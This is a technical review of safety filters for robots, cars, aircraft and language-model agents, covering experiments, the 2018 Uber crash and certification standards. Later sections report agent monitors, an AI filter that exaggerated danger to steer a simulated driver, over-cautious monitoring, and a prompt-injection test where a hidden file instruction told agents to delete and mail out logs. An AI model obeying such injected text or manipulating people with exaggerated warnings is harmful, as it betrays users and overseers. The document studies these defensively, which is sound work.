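The filter treats any transition with a score above a threshold as a failure. Reinforcement learning then finds a safety policy that avoids the known failures and the uncertain transitions. The policy also learns to avoid states in which every available action leads to one or the other.

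Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction, using recorded runs held out of training. This limits false alarms on familiar data but doesn't bound how many unfamiliar transitions the filter will miss, because they had no labelled examples of those. In the band task, raising the threshold by 0.3 increased the share of unsafe states labelled safe from 5 to 56 percent.

They also tested a car whose training data included the obstacle but had 1,000 careful runs and only 50 random ones. The plain latent filter labelled 30 percent of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5 percent for UNISafe. Over about 10,000 starting states from which the car could avoid the obstacle, the two safety policies had similar success rates, 98 and 97 percent, because most of those states were easy. But from 181 difficult states in which the car was heading towards the obstacle, the plain filter's policy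 avoided it 63 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for UNISafe.

### Pulling out the middle block

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while leaving the top block resting on the bottom one. The training data consisted of 3,000 successful and failed runs. Seo and colleagues tested each filter from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
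|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Plain latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, score that includes noise | 54% | 18% | 28% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate of the unfiltered policy, but one run in five still failed. It replaced 38 percent of the actions, compared with 7 percent for the plain filter. When the researchers did not subtract the noise (last row), the filter also flagged ordinary randomness as dangerous, so it prevented slightly more failures but often kept the arm from finishing.

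Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a transition can count as familiar even when the world model's prediction is wrong. The extra networks are also separate from the world model, so their disagreement may not reflect its errors. The conformal guarantee covers the detector but not the whole filter.

On a physical arm, UNISafe assisted a person playing Jenga. When 50 recorded motions that had made the tower collapse were replayed, the tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the plain filter. When the target block had a new colour, the uncertainty stayed below the threshold and the filter worked normally. When the scene looked very different from the training data, even the safety policy's action had an uncertainty score above the threshold, and the system stopped the robot.

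Stopping is a reasonable fallback for a robot arm on a table. A drone can't safely stop its motors in mid-air, so it would need a way to land that does not depend on the world model.

### An ensemble that agrees on the wrong answer

UNISafe detects unfamiliar transitions, but dynamics can change while everything looks familiar. Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a toy car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. They compared their filter with the plain latent filter, UNISafe, and Huriot and colleagues' adaptive filter, ACoFi.

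UNISafe's uncertainty score barely changed when the car entered the zone, and stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. Cao and Bansal then mapped the score over many positions and headings, and found no noticeable difference between inside and outside the zone. This is likely because the networks receive only the latent state and the action. If these look the same as in training, all the networks predict a step of normal length. In the formula for two networks, Δ is then close to zero, and so is the score.

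ACoFi also let the car crash. Its score compares the learned safety value with a target that comes partly from the same value function. For several steps in the zone, the target was at least as high as the learned value, as if the car were becoming safer. The score therefore stayed at zero, and the filter did not raise its threshold.

Huriot and colleagues had obtained better results in their own experiments. In one, a toy car's speed varied randomly at every step, by up to 100 percent in either direction, but averaged the speed used in training. Over 16 runs of about 600 steps, the safety value was below the designer's threshold for an average of 2.0 steps with ACoFi and 3.8 with a fixed-threshold filter. When the steering varied instead, the averages were 1.7 and 4.8.

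They also tested a simulated car that had to reach a series of goals among fixed and movable obstacles. In 25 runs of 1,000 steps, the fixed filter averaged 140 unsafe steps. ACoFi averaged 20 to 54, depending on the target error rate, and reached about as many goals.

However, these results count a step as unsafe when its learned safety value is low, and Huriot and colleagues did not report collisions with obstacles for either task. If the value function labels a dangerous state as safe, the filter may fail to intervene, and the step may not be counted as unsafe. Cao and Bansal caught this kind of mistake because they checked whether the car hit the obstacle.

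### Checking predictions against the camera

Cao and Bansal's filter, by contrast, uses the lowest safety value it finds within a radius of the predicted latent state. The radius depends on how far recent predictions were from what the camera showed.

Suppose the predicted state has a safety value of 0.5, and the value falls by at most 0.2 per unit of latent distance. The safety policy takes over at 0.15 or below. With a radius of 1, the lowest possible value is 0.3, so the task policy keeps control. With a radius of 2, it is 0.1, so the safety policy takes over. The radius starts at its upper limit, so the filter is most cautious before it has any observations.

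The prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the slippery zone. The radius grew, the lowest safety value fell, and the safety policy steered the car away from the obstacle.

They next simulated an arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The training data contained 1,714 safe and 1,286 failed runs. In one example, the new filter intervened in time, while the plain filter did so only after the vase had tilted too far to recover. A decoder can turn the worst state within the radius back into an image, which here showed the vase toppling. An engineer can use such images to see which danger made the filter intervene.

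Cao and Bansal first tested the filters with the world model's ordinary errors. They then doubled or halved the time step used in training, or delayed the model's camera images by up to four steps. With ordinary errors, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others. Under the changed conditions, it had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than the plain filter and ACoFi. UNISafe had the fewest failures under those conditions, but it often stalled the arm because its uncertainty score repeatedly crossed the threshold. In the toy car experiment, the same kind of score had stayed too low to prevent failure.

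### Throwing a tomato

In the hardware experiment, an arm threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. A throw failed if the tomato landed outside the bin. Cao and Bansal trained the world model on 350 successful and 150 failed throws, then replayed recorded motions under three conditions. In the first, the motions resembled the training data. In the second, a sudden jerk threw the tomato out of the dustpan. In the third, the world model received camera images that were ten steps old, a delay of about two-thirds of a second.

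For each condition, they replayed 20 failed throws, which a filter should rescue, and 20 successful ones, which it should leave alone. Testing four filters this way took 480 runs. All the filters rescued a significant number of the failed throws under familiar conditions. The table combines the other two conditions with the result from the slippery zone.

| Test | Plain filter | UNISafe | ACoFi | Cao and Bansal |
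|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy car 1.5 times faster | Crashed | Crashed | Crashed | Avoided the obstacle |
| Tomato jerked out | Few rescues | Many rescues | Few rescues | Many rescues |
| Images ten steps old | At most half as many rescues as the last filter | At most half as many | At most half as many | Most rescues |

With only 20 failed throws per filter and condition, even a filter with a perfect record could have a failure rate as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The recorded motions also continued regardless of what happened, so the experiment does not show how a task policy would respond to being interrupted.

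UNISafe did well on the jerk because its networks take the action as an input, and this action was unlike those in the data. It did badly with the delayed images because each was an ordinary picture of the task. Cao and Bansal suggest that the resulting predictions were wrong but still within the range the model had learned. Their own filter responded because the arm's movements no longer matched the images. As the dustpan tilted downwards, the model predicted a change the delayed images did not yet show.

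Comparing the world model's predictions with camera images can reveal a mismatch, but some corrupted images match the predictions. If a smear on the lens hides an obstacle, the model predicts an empty path and the camera shows one, so the prediction error stays small until the robot hits the obstacle. UNISafe might respond to the smear itself if it looks unusual enough, but not if similar smears were common in training. An independent sensor, such as a bumper or a laser scanner, could reveal the obstacle in either case.

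UNISafe can reject an unfamiliar action before the robot carries it out, while Cao and Bansal's filter can respond only after an error is observed. However, their filter can respond without identifying whether the error came from new dynamics, a delayed camera or a badly trained model.

### Estimating what has changed

A larger radius makes a filter more cautious but does not correct its predictions. Kwon and colleagues instead estimate the new dynamics while the robot is moving. Their method handles changes in parameters that the robot cannot measure directly, such as friction, mass and gravity.

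Their model predicts the next state as a weighted sum of several functions learned in advance. The robot fits the weights to its recent movements by least squares, so they reflect the current dynamics. A simple example is a toy car whose model has one function, the car's normal step, and one weight. If the car normally moves 5 cm per step but has just moved 7.5 cm, the weight becomes 1.5 and the next prediction is correct again.

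When the robot comes near an obstacle, the shield samples actions from the task policy and predicts each action's result one or two steps ahead. It scores each action by its predicted distance to danger minus a margin for recent prediction errors, then picks at random from the actions with the best scores. If no action has a positive score, the robot still carries out the best one, without a verified fallback plan.

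Kwon and colleagues tested this on two simulated robots with four tasks each. During training, they varied gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction between 0.3 and 1.7. They tested the robots on values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, with more obstacles. They combined the shield with a training method that steers the task policy away from actions with high long-term safety costs. Across the tasks, the combination consistently gave a good balance between reward and safety violations, even though the six competing algorithms received the true values of the hidden parameters. It increased the running time of an episode by 5 to 45 percent.

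This shield solves an easier problem than the latent filters do. It uses physical state variables and a known formula for danger, such as the distance to an obstacle, so it doesn't have to learn to recognize failures from images. Its predictions can be wrong if the learned functions cannot represent the new dynamics. Kwon and colleagues warn of "false confidence" when the training data cover extreme conditions poorly. They have tested the method only in simulation.

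### When the error appears too late

As Cao and Bansal acknowledge, their filter only reacts to errors. The toy car of Nakamura and colleagues shows how much a delay can matter. It can turn at up to 1.25 radians per second, so at 1 m/s its tightest turn has a radius R of 1/1.25 = 0.8 m. If the car is heading straight for the centre of an obstacle with radius r, it can avoid the obstacle as long as its distance from the centre is at least

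√(r² + 2Rr).

With r = 0.5 m, this is 1.02 m, or 0.52 m from the obstacle's edge. Suppose the car enters a zone where it moves at 1.5 m/s but turns no faster. Its tightest turn then has a radius of 1.2 m, so it must start turning 0.70 m from the edge. A filter that relies on the old speed will start the turn at 0.52 m, and the car will hit the obstacle.

At 1.5 m/s and 20 decisions per second, the car moves 7.5 cm per step. If the zone starts 0.9 m from the obstacle's edge, the filter has between two and three steps to detect the error and start turning the car. If the zone starts 0.6 m from the edge, the car cannot avoid a collision once it enters, even if the filter detects the change immediately and estimates the new speed perfectly.

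An engineer who knew that the car might reach 1.5 m/s could make it turn at 0.70 m everywhere. The filter would not have to detect the zone, but the car would keep an extra 18 cm from every obstacle even at its normal speed.

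## Over-cautious filters and the pressure to loosen them

The margins that protect a machine against unknown errors reduce its performance on every run, including the great majority in which nothing goes wrong. The machine moves more slowly, leaves tasks unfinished or overrides its operator for no visible reason. Nobody sees the accidents that the margins prevent, so the people who operate the machine have a constant reason to reduce them.

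### Where the caution comes from

A filter that assumes the car can brake at only 6 m/s², when it normally brakes at 8 m/s², keeps about 8 m of extra gap at 20 m/s. Other engineers on the project may add their own margins, each sensible by itself.

| Margin | Gap at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| Stopping distance at 8 m/s² | 25 m |
| Brakes may deliver only 6 m/s² | + 8.3 m |
| Brakes may respond 0.2 s late | + 4 m |
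| Distance sensor may be off by a metre | + 1 m |
| Filter intervenes at a safety value of 2 m instead of zero | + 2 m |
| Total | 40.3 m |

If weak brakes, a late response and a sensor error each occur on one stop in a hundred, independently, all three coincide on one stop in a million. The car keeps a margin for all three on every stop. This may still be justified, because a freezing morning could cause all three at once, but an engineer can judge it only by looking at the layers together. If every car in a lane is 4.5 m long and keeps its full stopping distance from the one ahead, the extra margins cut the lane's capacity from about 2,440 cars an hour to 1,610.

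The filter's design also adds caution. The survey *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) points out that a filter with a smaller safe set hands over to its backup controller more often. With a one-second horizon, a small terminal set limited the braking car to 8 m/s, and a shield that could only brake kept it farther from a parked vehicle than necessary. Barrier filters start braking earlier than a perfect filter because they brake more gently.

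### Caution without safety

Engineers can measure how cautious a filter is by the safe states it rejects, the actions it changes, the tasks it leaves unfinished, or its unnecessary interventions. Unnecessary interventions, which pilots call nuisances, resemble a language model's refusals of harmless requests. A filter can look cautious by one measure but not by another. For example, the predictive filter UPSi changed most of a simulated drone's actions but had little effect on its task.

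The block-plucking simulation of Seo and colleagues shows that caution can have large drawbacks and little benefit. Their ensemble-variance filter is the version of UNISafe whose uncertainty score includes ordinary randomness. They also adapted COMBO, a pessimistic learning method, to train a filter without any measure of uncertainty.

| Filter | Failed | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
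| None | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| COMBO | 41% | 12% | 55% |
| Ensemble variance | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The COMBO filter overrode more than half of the arm's actions but did not reduce the total number of failures. The ensemble-variance filter did reduce failures, but compared with UNISafe, it left about 200 more of the 1,000 runs unfinished and had only about 20 fewer failures. That difference in failures could be due to chance, so the extra caution may not have made the filter any safer than UNISafe.

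Adjusting a threshold is a much cruder remedy than improving the score. Loosening the threshold of Seo and colleagues' toy-car filter raised the share of safe states it recognised only from 93 to 98 percent, and made it miss more than half of the unsafe states. Tightening the threshold by the same amount from the original setting lowered the share of safe states recognised to 85 percent and raised the share of unsafe states recognised by only one percentage point. An operator who notices only the needless interventions would think the looser setting was better.

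### The freezing robot

In 2010, Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described an extreme form of caution that they called the freezing robot problem. A robot crossing a crowd predicts where each person might walk, and its uncertainty about each person grows the further ahead it predicts. In a dense crowd, the regions that people might occupy soon cover every way forward, so the robot stops or makes needless detours.

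A single person can be enough to make a planner over-cautious. Suppose someone 0.6 m wide walks down the middle of a 4 m wide corridor towards a robot of the same width. There is 1.7 m of free space on each side. If the person could drift sideways at up to 0.5 m/s, the guaranteed free space on each side shrinks by 0.5 m every second, and after 2.2 s it is too narrow for the robot. A planner that requires a guaranteed path past the person will therefore reject every path on which they meet after more than 2.2 s.

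Better predictions of each person's movements help, but Trautman and Krause argued that such predictions don't solve the problem. In a dense crowd, there may be no gap wide enough for the robot, even with a perfect prediction of where everyone would walk in its absence. People get through because others make room for them. Trautman and Krause therefore proposed predicting the movements of the robot and the people jointly, so that the planner can account for people stepping aside.

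This makes the robot less cautious by adding an assumption about human behaviour, which fails for someone looking at a phone. Recordings of crowds can't fully test the assumption, because the people in them don't react to the robot. But stopping can also be dangerous in some settings. A car that freezes in a motorway lane may avoid the obstacle ahead and still cause a collision behind it.

### What Uber switched off in Tempe

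On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Two months later, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported preliminary findings by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) that Uber had not enabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", and had disabled Volvo's built-in braking system.

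The final report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), distinguishes three design decisions:

- Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system took control. Both companies said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and would probably misread each other's signals. The brake module also had no way to choose between two braking commands.
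- When Uber's system detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. In that second it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the human operator could take over. Uber said that it did this because false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres for no reason.
- Uber's system limited its deceleration to 7 m/s² and the rate at which deceleration could change (the jerk) to 5 m/s³. If it could not avoid a collision within these limits, it did not brake hard to soften the impact. It sounded an alert and started to slow down gradually.

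Fear of false alarms thus explains the suppression, while the companies gave technical reasons for switching off Volvo's system.

The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle at different times. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its design did not allow for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph (19.3 m/s), and then suppressed braking for one second. The car hit her at 39 mph.

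Removing the suppression alone would not have saved her. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 m away. Stopping from 19.3 m/s takes 27 m at 7 m/s², and with a jerk limit of 5 m/s³ the brakes take 1.4 seconds to reach that deceleration. By a rough calculation, a car with these limits and no suppression would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. The police found that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, which would have stopped it within 21 m if the brakes had responded at once.

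Volvo simulated its own system on 20 variations of Herzberg's path. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the operator as the primary countermeasure in an emergency. But Uber's system gave her no alert when the suppression began. While the car was moving, she had spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also found that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it removed a layer of redundancy.

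After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its own radars and worked with Volvo on a priority rule for the brakes, so both systems could run together. It also removed the suppression, raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ and allowed hard braking to soften an impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was now testing at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop, whereas the limit in Tempe had been 45 mph. The result therefore does not show that the original fear of false alarms was unfounded.

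### A filter that pilots leave switched on

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) had to overcome the same fear of false alarms. It takes control of a fighter about to fly into the ground, pulls up at 5 g with the wings level, and hands control back. DVIDS's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes in which a working aircraft hits the ground under control. Earlier safety systems had not changed the accident rate per flight hour, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Many only gave warnings, which cannot help an unconscious pilot.

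*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the system's three design rules in order of priority: to do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft, to not impede the mission, and to avoid collisions. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

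It makes sense for Auto GCAS, a collision-avoidance system, to rank preventing collisions last among its priorities, because pilots can switch it off. Suppose a filter would prevent every crash but annoys pilots so much that they switch it off on a tenth of flights. If all flights are equally risky, it prevents 90 percent of crashes. Auto GCAS's designers aimed to prevent up to 98 percent of the kinds of accident that had happened before, which is better as long as pilots leave the system on.

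The developers tested what pilots would accept by having them fly towards terrain in different conditions and pull up at their own comfort threshold. The pilots rated their anxiety afterwards, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than intended. The "nuisance budget" is the time between the point where an automatic recovery stops being a nuisance and the last point where it can still clear the ground.

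Earlier designs measured the margin as a height. At 200 m/s in a 30-degree dive, an aircraft loses 100 m of height per second, so a 100 m buffer gives it one second. In a 5-degree descent, the same buffer lasts almost six seconds, so the system would interrupt ordinary low flying. Lyons and colleagues report that a margin in time works for all aircraft, provided the recovery is aggressive enough.

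*Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) makes this a formal requirement. Among other conditions, at least one control input must reach its maximum before the aircraft's closest approach to the ground. With γ = 1, the barrier filter on the braking car would fail this test because it never brakes fully, so a driver could fairly complain that it acted too soon.

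The system has saved lives. Space Daily's *NASA Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* describes the fourth confirmed rescue, of a student pilot who had passed out. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* projects that this system and a similar one for mid-air collisions will save a combined 34 aircraft and 25 pilots over 15 years, but that is the manufacturer's forecast. A count of rescues also leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent and times it intervened needlessly.

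Acting at the last instant requires a good model. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital terrain database. It therefore cannot detect an obstacle that is missing from the database. Pilots can also rely on the system too much. Lyons and colleagues, who interviewed 15 test pilots, warn that pilots who expect the system to save them may fly more aggressively. The designers had assumed that pilots would fly as they did before. Lyons and colleagues add that a display showing how close the system is to intervening builds trust but could encourage more aggressive flying.

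### What holds a margin in place

Pilots' ability to switch off Auto GCAS limited how cautious it could be. Functional-safety standards push toward more caution by requiring a company to justify the risk that remains. Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control system working correctly. IEC 61508 is the general standard, and ISO 26262 adapts it to cars. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system's intended function is inadequate, as when software cannot predict a jaywalker.

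These standards require engineers to identify hazards, assign a safety requirement to each and document the evidence that the machine meets it. They also require a demonstration that the risk is acceptable. Hess and colleagues write the acceptance criterion as

A_H = P(S|C) · P(C|E) · P(E|HB) · R_HB.

Here R_HB is the rate of hazardous behaviour, P(E|HB) the probability that it leads to a critical event, P(C|E) the probability that the event is uncontrollable, and P(S|C) the probability that severe harm follows.

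Suppose an automated car brakes too late once in 1,000 hours. Someone is in its path in one case out of ten, the car and its driver fail to avoid a collision in one of five such cases, and half of the collisions cause severe harm. Multiplying these rates gives one severe injury or death per 100,000 hours. If the criterion is one per 10 million hours, a filter could meet it by reducing the chance of a collision when someone is in the path, P(C|E), from 1/5 to 1/500. A manager who later wants fewer interventions would have to show that the overall rate still meets the criterion, so if the looser filter doubles P(C|E), another factor must be halved.

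The formula's result is only as accurate as the estimates used in it. Uber relied on its operator to control critical events, but she looked at the console for a third of the time, so an emergency had about a one-in-three chance of starting while she was looking away. Uber's test division had no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. The NTSB also found that federal guidance offered no means of evaluating an automated driving system, so little outside the company would have kept it from reducing a safety margin.

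Two newer documents cover learned components. ISO/IEC TR 5469, which gives guidance on using AI in safety-related systems, describes a monitor that checks whether the learned component is still working under the conditions its developers assumed, and a backup system that takes over if it is not. ISO/PAS 8800 requires supervisory logic that keeps the AI in a road vehicle within predefined limits, possibly with a backup that uses no AI. Hess and colleagues argue that safety filters fit this role well, because the filter's safe set defines precisely what the machine must not do, and engineers can prove that the backup controller keeps the machine inside that set.

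In the ideal case, the filter reduces P(C|E) to zero. Hess and colleagues stress that this requires accurate measurements and complete knowledge of the possible disturbances, states and actions, so a real filter can only lower the probability. Engineers also have to identify the hazards and define the operational design domain first, because the filter does neither. Proving that a safe set is valid can take as much work as validating the controller that the filter supervises, and it is still unclear whether filters reduce the total effort of testing and certification.

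### Relaxing a filter as data accumulate

Part of a filter's margin covers what engineers do not yet know, and data can make that part unnecessary. For example, the learned correction for the car's brakes cut the gap the car had to keep from 33 m to 30 m. Keeping the 33 m gap after that correction would slow the car without protecting anyone. Seo and colleagues expect more data to improve their filter, and suggest that a robot could use its own uncertainty to decide what to explore.

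Auto GCAS is a good example of how to do this. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that the developers performed more than 2,000 automatic recoveries in a 2010 test programme. They have since adjusted the trajectory predictions, the recoveries and the altitude buffers to protect pilots in more situations and to reduce nuisance activations. Better predictions can achieve both, whereas moving a threshold without changing the predictions, as in the toy-car test, reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

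To show with 95 percent confidence that the brakes fall short of 7 m/s² on fewer than one stop in a million, an engineer needs about 3 million stops without a shortfall. These have to be hard stops, on the roads and in the weather the car will encounter. A cautious filter brakes early and gently, so ordinary driving produces few hard stops. The engineer has to test the limit deliberately, as the Air Force's test pilots did.

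Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times by the day of the crash. Even if no car had hit a pedestrian there before, this record could not have ruled out a rate of one such collision in 17,000 drives. Operators told NTSB investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the cars were driving themselves, yet Uber's software had no way to represent this hazard.

Relaxing a margin should also be reversible. Hess and colleagues warn that conditions can drift away from those in the training data. If a supplier changes the brake pads, 3 million good stops with the old pads are weak evidence of how the new ones will perform, and the car needs its 33 m again until someone has tested them.

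## Safety filters around language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by writing text, which may become a command to a computer, a purchase or advice to a person. Most guardrails for language models classify each input or output as acceptable or unacceptable and block the unacceptable ones. Such a guardrail can approve a series of purchases that are each harmless but together leave the user unable to pay the rent.

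In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue that the safety of agents is a sequential decision problem. Harm comes from a series of actions and their effects on the world, so whether an action is safe depends on what the agent can still do afterwards. Safety filters for machines judge actions in the same way. The paper appeared in July 2026 in the proceedings of IASEAI, a conference on safe and ethical AI.

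### Rebuilding the parts of a filter

The state of the world can include facts that the agent never observes, such as how much risk a user is willing to take. The agent receives only text, so the filter works with a latent state, the language model's encoding of recent observations and actions. An action is a sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments. The dynamics include everything that turns this text into an effect, such as a program that converts "steer left" into a steering command, a shop's checkout page, or a person deciding whether to follow advice.

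Pandya and colleagues define the failure set by outcomes instead of words. For a shopping assistant, the margin could be the user's bank balance minus the monthly cost of living. The safety value and the maximal safe set follow from this margin as they do for a robot, but over latent states. As with latent filters on robots, the filter can't distinguish a safe situation from an unsafe one if both have the same encoding.

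The fallback is a recovery policy that writes a safer action to replace the one the filter rejected.

### Training the monitor and the recovery policy

ReGuard is a filter built by fine-tuning a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, with reinforcement learning in a simulator. It learns a discounted safety value for each pair of latent state and action, using the definition that Fisac and colleagues introduced for robots and a discount factor of 0.99. Both the monitor and the recovery policy come from these values. ReGuard lets the task agent's proposed action go ahead if its value is positive, and otherwise replaces it with an action of its own.

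The model's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, most of which would make no sense at any given point, so training considers only tokens to which the original model assigns high probability. The world changes only when an action is complete, so training applies no discount between tokens of the same action. At run time, ReGuard adds a multiple of each token's safety value to the original model's score for that token and samples from the result, which keeps the text coherent. Training took 66 to 150 hours on one graphics processor, depending on the task.

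### Steering a car through text

In the first test, a simulated car moves at constant speed along a road with two round obstacles. At each step, the agent reads a description of the car's position, heading and surroundings, and chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. The car has only three state variables, so Pandya and colleagues could train a reference filter on the true state to approximate an ideal filter.

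Each recovery policy first drove the whole way. The two one-step policies learned from judgements of single actions, made by either the reference filter or a language model.

| Policy | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reference, given the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| One-step training, judged by the reference | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| One-step training, judged by a language model | 44.4% | 55.6% |
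| GPT-5, minimal thinking, no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

One-step training worked well only with the reference as judge, and an engineer who had such a reference would not need another filter.

GPT-5 was far too cautious as a monitor. It approved only 2 percent of the actions after which its own driving would have stayed safe, while ReGuard approved 99 percent of the corresponding actions for its own driving. But ReGuard rejected only 56 percent of the actions after which its own driving failed, so it often approved actions that required a recovery it could not carry out. A discount factor of 0.99 can contribute to this error, as it did for the braking car.

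Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard to supervise three Llama models of different sizes, without retraining it for each. They compared it with Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, which they retrained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. ReGuard gave the highest success rate with all three agents. Llama Guard had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation stopped whenever it flagged an action. With Llama Guard, the car reached its goal no more often than without a filter.

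Giving Llama Guard a recovery policy, even the good one trained by the reference, barely helped. The classifier had learned to detect imminent crashes but not the earlier states from which a crash was unavoidable, so it handed over control too late for any steering to prevent the crash.

### Shopping and giving advice

In the second test, set in a simulated shop, the agent had to bring the user's cart below a $50 budget by removing at most five items before checkout. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, and three Llama models without extra training succeeded with four or five. With so few carts, these differences could be due to chance. In one example, the largest of the Llama models removed items without accounting for the more expensive ones that would remain.

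In the third test, ReGuard could only advise a simulated driver, played by another language model. ReGuard received the steering direction from the reference filter, so the test measured whether ReGuard's wording could persuade the driver. When ReGuard intervened only on actions it classified as unsafe, the share of safe arrivals rose from 44.9 to 64.2 percent, with interventions on 62 percent of steps. With a driver that responded only to urgent advice, the share rose from 26.4 to 41.6 percent, with interventions on 72 percent of steps.

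With the second driver, ReGuard stressed the danger and wrote its suggested action in capitals. The safety margin rewards any wording that makes the driver avoid the obstacle, whether the warning is accurate or exaggerated.

All of these results are empirical evidence of safety, and the filter was trained and evaluated in the same simulators. The driving tests also kept the two obstacles in fixed positions, so they do not show whether ReGuard could handle a different road. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many agents lack a simulator that reliably reports harmful outcomes. Their filter also enforces only one safety specification, which is fixed before training.

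### When refusing to act is unsafe

Refusal is a safe fallback only if the situation stays out of the failure set without further action. This is usually true when someone asks a chatbot for instructions to build a bomb, the kind of request refusals were designed for. But if the shopping agent refuses to act, checkout still happens and the user goes over budget, and if the driving agent refuses, the car keeps moving towards the obstacle.

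An agent's earlier actions can also make it unsafe to block a later one. Suppose an agent is moving a company's records to a new server and deletes each old copy as it goes. The last step is to point the company's website to the new server. If a filter blocks that step, the website stops working. To prevent this, the filter would have to check before the first deletion that the agent could either finish the move or undo it, just as a predictive filter checks for a fallback plan before each action.

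In conversation, an unhelpful answer can itself do harm. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) warn in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* that a response that misses a person's urgency or distress may seem dismissive and make their anxiety worse.

### A certificate from ordinary logs

A much stronger guarantee is possible when stopping is safe. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, build a shield for agents that act through tool calls, such as reading or deleting a file. An engineer describes the situation using a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write and whether it is in a protected directory. As with the water tank, this gives a finite model, so a computer can check every state. One permitted action, HALT,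 hands control to a person and ends the task.

The engineer also lists the possible results of each type of call in each state. The shield estimates their probabilities from the first n results in the logs, with n fixed before anyone looks at the data. It then allows for every set of probabilities whose total absolute difference from the estimate is at most

β = √((2/n) ln((2^k − 2)R/δ)),

where k is the number of possible results, R is the number of state–action pairs and δ is the permitted chance that any of the estimates is off by more than its β.

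Suppose a call can have a harmless or a harmful result, and all 4,000 logged calls were harmless. With 96 state–action pairs and δ = 0.05, β is 0.064. The shield can shift a probability of β/2 from the harmless result to the harmful one, so its worst-case chance of harm is 3.2 percent per call. Over ten such calls, the risk could reach 28 percent. For any pair with fewer than n logged results, the shield's worst case is that the worst listed result is certain.

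The computer works backwards from the end of the task to find the highest risk that any choice of permitted actions could produce. It forbids actions until this risk is within a limit the engineer sets. With confidence 1 − δ, the risk stays within this limit for any agent behind the shield, so the guarantee still holds if the language model is replaced.

Baheri and Wei first checked the certificate on a small grid where they knew the true probabilities. In 100 independent data sets at each of two sizes, the true risk never exceeded the certified risk. They then built a file-system sandbox and collected 4,000 episodes from a scripted agent that never did anything dangerous. The resulting shield forbade 4.2 percent of state–action pairs. A simpler shield, which treated the logged frequencies as exact, certified zero risk, but an adversarial agent could cause harm every time because the dangerous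 calls had never appeared in the logs.

They also applied the shield to language-model agents. In 39 of each agent's 150 episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the system's logs and mail them out, an attack called prompt injection. When the shield blocked a call, the agent could try again, but four blocked calls in a row ended the episode. The table shows results without the shield first, then with it.

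| Agent | Unsafe episodes | Successful episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% / 0% | 99.3% / 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 78.7% / 0% | 3.3% / 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 20.7% / 0% | 55.3% / 55.3% |

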